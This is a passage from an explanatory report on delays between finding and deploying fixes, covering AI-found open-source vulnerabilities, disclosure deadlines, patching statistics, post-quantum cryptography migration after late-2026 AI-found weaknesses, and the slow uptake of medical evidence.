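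Mozilla owns its code, pays its engineers and has worked closely with Anthropic, so it is hard to say which of the three causes matters most. One way to separate their effects would be to pay the maintainers of some randomly chosen overloaded projects and see whether they fix more of the same kinds of reports than maintainers of the other overloaded projects do.

### Attempts to widen the narrow stage

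On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that open-source projects can join. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Enrolled projects receive the model's reports before any human has reviewed them. They can tell the scanner what to test and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports at any time. The reports carry no publication deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

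Before the launch, professional testers assessed 97 findings, from 48 projects, that an early version of the service had rated as serious. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. If the service stays that accurate, maintainers will waste little time on imaginary flaws. They may still disagree about whether a real flaw matters, as the curl results suggest.

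The scanner solves Anthropic's problem by moving the checking to the maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *OSS Scanner* that whether it also solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. Those projects could fix more flaws if they heard about them sooner, but the scanner does little for maintainers who already have a long queue.

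Money might do more for maintainers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The company is also working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort and process reports. The credits pay for the use of AI models, which can make fixes quicker to write, but they don't directly pay for the hours maintainers spend reviewing those fixes. Part of the money will go to changes that make a program resistant to a whole class of flaws. If these changes succeed, maintainers will have fewer flaws to fix.

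Finders are also shortening their disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Anthropic argues that the 90-day custom assumed that fixes were written at human speed and that two finders would rarely find the same flaw. Models can now help write fixes, and different models can increasingly find the same flaws.

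A shorter deadline may move security work ahead of other tasks, but it doesn't give maintainers more hours to do it. If a fix isn't ready in time, attackers learn the details of the flaw before users can protect themselves by installing the fix. Anthropic acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a suggested patch where possible and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* policy, maintainers who are making progress can also ask for a 14-day extension. Even the old deadline has proved hard to enforce. In November, some serious flaws were still unpublished after 90 days, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

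Whether the change protects users depends largely on how soon someone else finds the same flaw. Anthropic says it sees such rediscoveries more often as models improve, but gives no rate. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects few people if rediscovery typically takes a few weeks, but if it takes many months, publishing after 30 days could expose users to attacks they would otherwise have avoided.

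## From a written fix to an installed one

Once a security fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. The release can therefore increase the danger to customers who have not yet installed the fix.

### Why a released fix waits

Suppose the supplier of a hospital's database releases a fix. The hospital's technicians first have to find out which machines run that database. Few large organisations have a complete inventory of their software, and the database may be built into a product with another name. The technicians then install the fix on a test system to check that patient records still open. If they do, the departments that would lose access while the database restarts have to approve the change. They may agree only to a maintenance window, such as two hours on the first Sunday of the month.

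There is no convenient time to update some equipment. Intensive-care monitors run day and night, and a factory may stop its production line for maintenance only once a year. The maker of a medical scanner may also need to test an update with its own software before the hospital installs it, and the hospital can do little to speed up the testing.

Repair times vary with the type of equipment. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by Qualys, a company that scans its customers' computers for flaws, examines 52 flaws that attackers used. On laptops and other user devices, which companies can often update automatically, the median repair took less than 14 days. The median was 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic, an Oracle program that runs business applications, and 232 days for one in the software of Cisco network equipment. Qualys attributes the gap to maintenance windows, the cost of downtime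 and updates that someone has to install by hand.

### What the yearly figures count

The most widely quoted figures on patching come from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, in which the US telecommunications company Verizon combined data from more than 13,000 organisations. The report concentrates on the KEV catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that it knows attackers have used. Organisations have more reason to fix these flaws than almost any others.

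In 2025 organisations fully patched 26 percent of the KEV flaws that scanners found on their machines, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11.

Verizon counts each flaw once per organisation, and includes it in the 26 percent only if the organisation has patched every affected machine, so a company that updates 999 laptops out of 1,000 doesn't qualify. Organisations had patched another 58 percent of the flaws on only some machines, and 16 percent on none. The 16 flaws per organisation include old ones, because Verizon counts every flaw that was in the catalogue by the end of 2025 and that a scanner still found.

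The median time from detecting a flaw to patching the last affected machine in an organisation was 43 days. Organisations fully patched only about a quarter of the flaws, so this median must leave out most of them.

Qualys, which supplied data for another part of Verizon's report, gives a median of only nine days from detection to repair. Both figures can be right, because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate instance. Suppose 100 of a hospital's computers have the same flaw. The hospital updates 60 office computers on day 9, another 39 over the next three weeks, and the last one, which controls a scanner, on day 43. The median instance closes on day 9, but the hospital needs 43 days to patch the flaw fully. If the last computer never gets the update, this flaw drops out of the 43-day statistic, while the median for the 99 closed instances is still nine days.

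An attacker may need only one unpatched machine, so the longer figure is often a better guide to the danger. But the danger also depends on the machine, since a scanner that nobody can reach from outside the hospital is much safer than a public web server.

### More flaws or slower repairs

Qualys' data also let us estimate how much of the backlog came from a heavier load and how much from slower repair. The data cover more than a billion instances of KEV flaws over four years, each running from November to October. The last two years compare as follows.

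| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Repaired before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Still open 7 days after detection | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| Still open 7 days after listing | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Still open 28 days after listing | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Still open 364 days after listing | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Median days from detection to repair (closed instances only) | 9 | 9 |

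At day 28, about 80 million instances were open in 2024 and about 184 million in 2025, an increase of about 105 million. If the open share had stayed at 27 percent, the extra 231.5 million instances would have added about 62 million to the backlog. The rise in the open share from 27 to 35 percent, applied to the 2025 load, accounts for the other roughly 42 million.

The second number depends on the order of the calculation. With the 2024 load, the same rise in the open share would have added only about 24 million. Either way, the heavier load explains most of the growth. Verizon reports that the number of organisations in the data hardly changed, so new customers can't explain much of the increase. Qualys concludes that its customers worked as fast as before but that the work grew faster than their capacity.

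Verizon also suggests that patching may have a theoretical speed limit, which it calls a "speed of light". In every year since 2022, roughly 60 to 70 percent of instances were still open after a week, despite better tools and more pressure from regulators. Verizon presents this as a possible first measurement of that limit.

The figures don't fit a fixed limit on how much work people can do. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of instances grew almost eightfold. If organisations had closed only as many in the first week after detection as they did in 2022, they would have closed about 5 percent of the 2025 instances in that week, but they closed about 40 percent. The load also more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, yet the share still open at day 28 fell from 34.8 percent to 27 percent. One reason organisations could close so many more is that an instance is a poor measure of work, since a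 technician who sends an update to 5,000 laptops closes 5,000 instances at once.

Schedules could produce the same ceiling without any shortage of staff. If a fifth of an organisation's machines updated themselves within days and the rest waited for a monthly maintenance window, about 7/30 of the waiting machines would reach their window in the first week. The organisation would then close 0.2 + 0.8 × 7/30, or about 39 percent, of its flaws that week, however many it had. These proportions are invented, but they show that a steady first-week figure needn't mean technicians are working at their limit. More frequent windows would raise that figure.

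Some of the apparent slowdown in 2025 may also come from the date used to start the count. The share still open a week after CISA's listing rose by 8.1 points, but the share still open a week after detection rose by only 1.9 points. One possible reason is that CISA listed flaws sooner. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) puts the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing at 8.5 days in 2024 and 5 days in 2025. An earlier listing leaves less time to patch beforehand, so more instances will be open when the count begins, even if technicians work at the same pace. The 42 million therefore shouldn't all be attributed to slower work.

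Even fixes that need no patch can take a long time. Verizon examined weak passwords and excessive access rights in cloud accounts, which administrators can correct in the account settings. Resolving half of the cases took almost eight months. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the delay often comes from deciding who should do the work and what it might disrupt.

Qualys sells software that automates repairs, and it uses the supposed limit to argue that organisations need such software. Its figures for laptops support that argument, because automation already works well on them, but they give less reason to expect the same result for a hospital database or a network router. Software can prepare and test an update within minutes, but the hospital still has to decide when it can take the database offline.

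### Attacks that come before the fix

Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates computer break-ins, tracks the average time from a patch's release to attackers' first use of the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 it was −1 day, meaning that attacks began on average a day before the patch was released, and Mandiant estimates −7 days for 2025.

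A negative average means that attacks typically began before the patch came out. Suppose attackers use ten flaws, seven of them for the first time 16 days before the patch and three of them 14 days after it. The average is (7 × −16 + 3 × 14) / 10 = −7 days. Flaws that attackers use before a patch is available are called zero-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that in 2023 zero-days made up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant analysed.

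Faster patching can't prevent an attack that happens before a patch exists. A hospital that installs every update within an hour is as exposed to such an attack as one that takes a month. Defenders could reduce the risk by finding flaws earlier or by using protections that don't depend on knowing the flaw, such as dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest.

But Mandiant's average includes only flaws that attackers used, and it records only when each flaw was first attacked. Many victims are attacked later. At least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch arrived in July 2025, and three more attacked it afterwards. Organisations that patched quickly could still avoid attacks by the later groups.

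Follina, a flaw disclosed in 2022, let attackers take over a computer through a Word document. Qualys reports that the average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines. It multiplies the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stayed open, which gives about 12,000 machine-days before the flaw became public and about 20,800 afterwards. If every organisation had closed the flaw on the day it became public, they would have avoided only the later 20,800 machine-days, about 63 percent of the total.

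Qualys' 52 flaws also include many where quicker repair might have prevented attacks. Attackers used 29 of the 52 on or before the day of public disclosure. They first used about 17 others after disclosure but before the average organisation had finished its repairs. One of these was the WebLogic flaw, which attackers first used 71 days after disclosure and which organisations took an average of 242 days to repair. Qualys chose flaws with complete attack records, so these proportions may not hold for less prominent ones.

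More recent evidence makes quick installation look more valuable again. Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* in September 2026, and a news report by Greig (2026) gives its main figures. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. In those eight months attackers used 141 of the newly disclosed flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributes the increase mainly to attacks on flaws that already had patches, not to a surge of zero-days.

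The analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and read security notices, which would make it easier to turn a published fix into an attack. In one case, an AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. A customer who installed updates once a month would probably have been too late.

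Exploited flaws are also causing more of the harm. They were the first step in 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and became the most common way in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a similar figure of 32 percent from Mandiant's own investigations for 2025, but exploits had already been the most common way in for five years in Mandiant's data. The two firms see different victims, so the rise in Verizon's data may partly reflect which cases reached it.

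### Choosing what to fix first

The number of new security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The French technology site Clubic reported the count in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), along with VulnCheck's estimate that attackers use only about 1.4 percent of flaws.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed roughly constant. If that continues and the total number of flaws doubles, so will the number exploited. Estimates of the share also depend heavily on who is counting. A share of 1.4 percent would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws out of 100,000, ten times as many as Google counted up to August. For 2025, Qualys counted 357 out of 48,172, or 0.74 percent, but included only flaws that attackers could use remotely and for which working attack code existed.

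By any of these counts, organisations could leave most flaws for later if they knew in advance which ones attackers would exploit. They can't learn this from the KEV catalogue, because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. They have to rely on clues, such as whether the affected machine can be reached from the internet and whether attack code is already circulating.

For older flaws, Verizon offers a rule based on six years of data on about 1,000 flaws. The chance that attackers will return to a flaw within the next month falls by about half after 30 days without an attack, halves again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After a year without attacks, a flaw is about as likely to be attacked as one that has never been attacked. Verizon suggests that a recently attacked flaw outside the catalogue may deserve attention before a listed one with no recent attacks. It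 warns that AI could upset this pattern by making it easier for attackers to keep many attacks in use at once.

Nearly half of the KEV flaws with recent activity were under attack almost every day. Four fifths of those dated from before 2024, which gave organisations about two years' notice. Finding these older flaws and writing fixes for them can't be what is delaying protection, so the case that installation is the binding constraint is strongest for them.

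CISA has turned this kind of sorting into a rule for US federal agencies. It issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026, eight days after the executive order behind it. The directive uses four criteria to assign each flaw a deadline of 3, 14 or 60 days. In a trial, 1 percent of flaws got the 3-day deadline, and 60 percent could wait.

A three-day deadline is demanding, given that organisations in Qualys' data still had about 60 percent of known-exploited instances open a week after detecting them. The directive doesn't give agencies more technicians, so its success depends on whether postponing less urgent work frees enough time for the urgent 1 percent. The postponed flaws may then take less effort than fixing each one separately, because a routine upgrade can close dozens at once. Success can be measured by the share of three-day flaws that agencies close on time and, more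 importantly, by whether fewer agencies suffer break-ins.

### When an update causes the damage

A short deadline leaves less time for testing. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon program, which watches computers for signs of attack. The update was supposed to help Falcon recognise new attack methods, but it made Windows machines crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

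CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon so that others would encounter any problems first. This didn't protect them, because the setting applied to the program and not to the files that describe new attacks.

In November 2026, a series of outages again raised the question of haste in patching. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to urgent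 patching of flaws that AI had found, but that doesn't show that patching caused the other outages.

Testing an update before installing it is worthwhile when the test saves more on average than the delay costs. Suppose an update has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100,000 outage in a hospital system, and a five-day test would catch the problem. The test saves $1,000 on average. If each day without the update also carries a 0.01 percent chance of a $5 million break-in, waiting five days costs $2,500 on average, so the hospital should skip the test or shorten it to a day. If attackers have shown no interest in the flaw and the daily risk is a hundredth as large, waiting costs only $25 and the full test is worthwhile.

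In practice, nobody knows these probabilities well. Technicians also have a reason to test for longer than the arithmetic would justify. A technician whose update stops a ward will be blamed that afternoon, whereas a break-in months later may have many possible causes.

### Automatic updates

Browsers and phones avoid most of this delay because their makers handle the installation. A browser downloads the update in the background and switches to the new version when the user next restarts it, so the user doesn't need an inventory, a test system or a committee.

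Makers often use a staged rollout to limit the damage from a bad update. They send the update to perhaps 1 percent of devices, watch for crashes and complaints, then extend it to 10 percent and eventually to everyone, stopping if something goes wrong. CrowdStrike's faulty update was automatic but went out without stages. If the company had sent it to 1 percent of the affected machines first and noticed the crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

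Releasing a fix in stages takes time, and attackers can start studying it as soon as the first devices receive it. A two-week rollout would have been too slow for the BeyondTrust flaw. A maker can shorten the stages when attacks are already under way, but it will then notice fewer problems before the update reaches everyone.

This works for browsers because there are millions of nearly identical copies. A problem that affects one user in a thousand will show up quickly in a 1 percent trial. Most failures also do little harm, since a person whose browser crashes can restart it or use another one, and the maker can send a correction the same day.

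A hospital may have two scanners of a particular model, so updating one first puts half of that capacity at risk. Other hospitals' experience helps only if they have connected the same model to similar systems. A factory's control software may be unique to the plant. Both kinds of equipment can stay in use for many years after the maker stops supporting their software, and by then no updates will arrive. Operators also often keep such machines off the internet to protect them from attackers, which blocks automatic downloads too.

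Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, said at its launch that "patch faster" was no longer a useful argument, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. He recommends protections that reduce what attackers can reach, such as network segmentation. In the same article, Rich Mogull of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to take inventory and start with exposed equipment such as web servers and internet gateways. A hospital that can't restart its scanner this month could let it communicate only with the image archive. That would also give some protection against flaws not yet reported, but the hospital would first have to know that the scanner is on the network and which other systems it needs.

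## Replacing cryptography before it can be broken

When a supplier fixes a flaw in a hospital's database, the hospital can install the fix and keep using the database. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is harder to fix, because a program that uses the weak method is insecure even if its code has no flaws. The hospital has to replace the method, and so does everyone it exchanges data with.

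Most concern is about public-key cryptography. In ordinary encryption, both sides use the same secret key, so they first need a safe way to share it. Public-key methods let two computers agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap, which cryptographers call key establishment. They also provide digital signatures, which show who sent a message or made a program and that nobody has altered it since. When a patient opens a hospital's website, the browser uses key establishment to set up encryption, then uses digital signatures to check that the site belongs to the hospital. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi, cars and electrical grids among the things that cryptography protects.

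Most of these systems rely on RSA or on elliptic curves. Both use calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. For example, an ordinary computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but if they are large enough, no publicly known method lets it recover them from the product in a reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could recover them quickly. Nobody has built one yet, though the R Street Institute points to designs from 2026 that bring it closer. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on other mathematical problems, which researchers believe even a quantum computer can't solve quickly.

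### Why nobody can switch alone

A standards body first has to choose a new method and specify it exactly, so that different companies' products work together. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this. Protocol designers then decide how browsers and servers will agree to use the method, programmers add it to software libraries, and manufacturers build it into chips and smart cards. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, have to issue new certificates, and browsers have to accept them. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) covers all these layers and the applications that depend on them.

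The hospital can't turn off the old method until its laboratory, pharmacy and insurers can use the new one. If it supports both in the meantime, its connection to the partner slowest to switch remains as weak as before. Some of its equipment may have the old method built into the hardware. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns organisations buying such equipment now that they may later have to replace it at great expense.

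### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. Some secrets are already at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years that the data must stay secret, y is the number of years that migration will take, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old system.

The test includes x because attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. In NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), three US agencies warned that attackers could be doing this. By December 2026 the NSA was stating this as fact in a press release, which Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

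Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years (x), needs 8 years to migrate (y) and expects the old encryption to last for 12 (z). Then x + y is 18, six more than z. Records sent in the first two years are safe because their ten years will be over before attackers can read them. Records sent in the other six years will become readable too early. For example, a record sent just before the switch should stay secret until year 18, but attackers can read it in year 12.

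Now suppose an unexpected discovery cuts z to 6. Everything the hospital sent in the past four years is at risk, and so is everything it sends before the switch. During the last two years of the migration, attackers can read new records as soon as the hospital sends them.

The table shows how many years' worth of records attackers could read too early, if they had recorded all of the hospital's traffic.

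| Migration time (y) | z = 12 | z = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 6 | 12 |
| 4 years | 2 | 8 |
| Immediate | 0 | 4 |

Halving the migration time protects four years of records in both cases. But once z, the number of years until the encryption can be broken, has fallen to 6, even an immediate switch leaves four years of records exposed, because attackers already have copies of them.

Replacing signatures is less urgent in one respect, because a forger can't impersonate a website in the past. Signatures for website logins need to stay secure for almost no time after they are used, so the migration only has to finish before the current methods can be broken. Long-lived equipment is an exception. A car that checks its software updates with a built-in method needs that method to stay secure for as long as the car is on the road.

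Nobody knows z, and attackers who make a discovery have strong reasons to keep it secret, so defenders may have less time than they think.

### The SHA-1 precedent

SHA-1 shows how long it can take to replace a cryptographic method. It is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover this fingerprint instead of the whole file. Anyone who can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint (a collision) can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the harmful one.

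In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a way to find SHA-1 collisions about 2,000 times faster than by trial and error, though it still required too much computation to carry out. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. NIST plans to finish retiring SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the theoretical attack.

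NIST had already published SHA-2, the main replacement hash function, by 2002. The delay was in getting people to use it. In 2016, for instance, Mozilla agreed to an exception for the payment company Worldpay because thousands of its card terminals could not handle SHA-2 certificates.

But the 25 years overstate the danger. The major browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities during 2017, so one of the most exposed uses ended after about 12 years. Many of the remaining uses don't depend on preventing collisions. Even 12 years was barely enough, though, since the first practical collision appeared at about the same time.

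Encryption has to be replaced earlier than a hash function like SHA-1. A SHA-1 collision doesn't reveal old secrets, so replacing SHA-1 shortly before the first practical attack was soon enough for most purposes. But a hospital whose records must stay secret for ten years would have to replace its encryption ten years before an attack.

### The post-quantum timetable

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after a decade of work (CipherWatch, *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away*, 2026). ML-KEM is for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures.

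The main US deadlines come from NSA purchasing rules, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and the report by Moody and colleagues that NIST released on 27 October (NIST, 2026). Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every key size it now approves. Organisations may keep using deprecated methods at their own risk. NIST will disallow the old methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

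| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must comply with the NSA's post-quantum rules |
| 2030 | The most important federal systems must use post-quantum key establishment |
| 2031 | The same systems must use post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | Federal agencies must finish migrating |

By Mosca's test, these dates are late for data that must stay secret for a long time. If an agency switches at the end of 2035 and its records must stay secret for ten years, the old encryption has to hold until the end of 2045. For an important system that switches at the end of 2030 and has the same ten-year requirement, it has to hold until the end of 2040.

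Adoption has been quickest where a few companies control both ends of a connection. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum key establishment. Browser makers had switched it on through automatic updates and Cloudflare had enabled it on its servers, so most users had to do nothing. Post-quantum signatures were further behind, and public certificate authorities were not yet issuing post-quantum certificates to websites.

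In January 2026, CISA (2026) listed kinds of products that used the new standards or were moving to them, including cloud services and web software. But CipherWatch wrote in April that most organisations had not yet inventoried where they used cryptography. Both can be true because an organisation may use the new standards in some places and not others. For example, a patient's connection to a hospital's website may use post-quantum cryptography while the hospital's link to its laboratory still uses RSA.

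### The findings of late 2026

AI had already affected the choice of new methods by July 2026, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because researchers were still choosing the replacements and could drop the weak ones and gain confidence in the rest. He made an exception for the possibility that AI might undermine all of the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

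On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes lattices as high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard to navigate without one. The most prominent result was a new quantum computer attack on lattices with a regular structure, the kind both standards use.

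The amount of computation the attack needs grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each structured piece of the lattice. This quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth. If the attack took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling n from 512 to 1,024 would multiply the number of steps by 2^19. If it took 2^n steps, the same doubling would multiply them by 2^512.

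At the sizes in use, however, the attack needs far too much computation to be practical. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside experts, describes the attack's scale as "galactic". Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are impractical. The standards also keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more pieces, so the slower growth in n doesn't directly apply to them.

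The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether this will make the standards easier to break. It recommended continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

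On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The two companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had told the US government and are withholding their methods.

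Neither company named the algorithms. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in use, but would not say whether an attack required a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Some outside experts suspect that the problem affects a widely used type of elliptic curve (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*), but officials have not confirmed this.

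### What officials called urgent

On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. The same day, in a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, it said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. The agencies called for a prompt upgrade, and eight technology companies backed them in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

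The officials thus treated the migration as urgent, but not as an emergency. They didn't tell the public to stop using banks or websites. In accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve for national security systems, but it didn't say that anyone had broken them. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA also suggested larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official cited by Soghoian, called the migration a strategic priority and said that people were reading too much into the warnings.

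The published deadlines had not changed by 5 December. Soghoian reports that NIST promised a more aggressive timetable only five weeks after issuing its long-awaited final report. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept 1 January 2031 as its target for the highest-priority work, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026).

### How far migration can speed up

For some systems, the undisclosed findings may have shortened z, the time until the cryptography can be broken, though the public can't tell by how much. A single research team can shorten z in weeks or less, but shortening y, the time needed to replace the cryptography, requires thousands of organisations to change equipment and software they share.

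Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own cryptography migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Much of their original schedule therefore reflected priorities rather than technical limits. Both are rich software companies with many engineers, so a hospital with old scanners can't expect to match them. But the eight companies that backed the government's call include major suppliers of phones, browsers and cloud services, and each upgrade they make can shorten the migration for many customers.

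Soghoian fears that replacing cryptography in a rush, like the Y2K upgrade but without the years of planning and testing, could take down important systems. Organisations can reduce that risk by starting with the data that must stay secret longest and upgrading the rest on a more careful schedule.

They can also prepare for the next discovery. The review group recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. It also recommends agile systems, in which engineers can replace one method without rebuilding everything around it. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), Britain's NCSC gives a similar reason for planning ahead: cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. An agile system might take as long to build as any other, but its next migration should be much shorter.

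For now, adoption is the main limit for most users of RSA and elliptic curves, because tested replacements exist and most of the remaining work is deploying them. This depends on the replacements remaining secure. If someone made the lattice attack practical, organisations that had moved to ML-KEM would need another method of key establishment, and NIST took a decade to produce the first set of standards. The review group therefore wants NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics now, even if they are less efficient.

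## From medical evidence to ordinary care

A hospital can expect new encryption to do the same job as the old, but nobody knows whether a new treatment helps patients until it has been tested on them. Testing takes years, and doctors may then take years more to change what they do. The testing produces knowledge, while the delay afterwards mostly postpones the benefit. Faster adoption can shorten only that delay, but the best-known figure for medicine's slowness includes both periods.

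### The path of a finding

Suppose a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a new drug, finds that the drug prevents heart attacks. The researchers first have to publish the result. *From registration to publication*, a 2020 study of 168 Dutch academic trials, found a median of 30 months between enrolling the last patient and publication. Nearly a quarter of the trials were still unpublished after five years.

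Other researchers then include the trial in a systematic review, which combines the results of all the trials on a question. A panel of specialists uses the review to write a guideline, and an insurer or health service decides whether to pay for the drug. In England, the health service normally has three months to fund a drug after its assessment body, NICE, recommends it. Hospitals add the drug to their order forms and train their staff. Even then, a doctor who agrees with the guideline may forget it at the end of a long clinic.

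Many trials are never cited in a guideline. *Investigator initiated trials versus industry sponsored trials* (2021) followed 691 trials and found that 68 percent were published in a journal, 45 percent were included in a systematic review and 26 percent were cited in a guideline. A guideline doesn't need to cite every trial, so the other 74 percent were not all wasted. Doctors can also have good reasons for not following a trial's results. *Surgical implementation gap*, a 2022 study of surgery in England, found that decision-makers had considered the trials they didn't follow, and that the rest of the evidence often gave them plausible reasons not to.

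### Where the 17 years come from

Researchers often state that 14 percent of original research reaches patients, and that this takes 17 years. The source is a 2000 review by Balas and Boren, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. They added up estimates for separate stages from separate studies, rather than following any findings for the whole period. The estimates were 0.5 years for a journal to accept a paper, 0.6 to print it, 0.3 for databases to list it, 6 for it to reach reviews and textbooks, and 9.3 for doctors to act on it, for a total of 16.7 years.

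The 9.3-year estimate is based on nine procedures. The calculation divides the share of patients receiving each procedure by the number of years since a landmark trial. The average increase was 3.2 percentage points a year, so a procedure would take 15.6 years to reach half of patients. Subtracting 6.3 years for the evidence to reach databases and textbooks leaves 9.3. The last column below applies the same method to each procedure separately.

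| Procedure | Landmark trial | Share of patients (year) | Years to reach 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 26 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 45 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 28 |
| Diabetic eye exam | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 21 |
| Beta-blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 12 |
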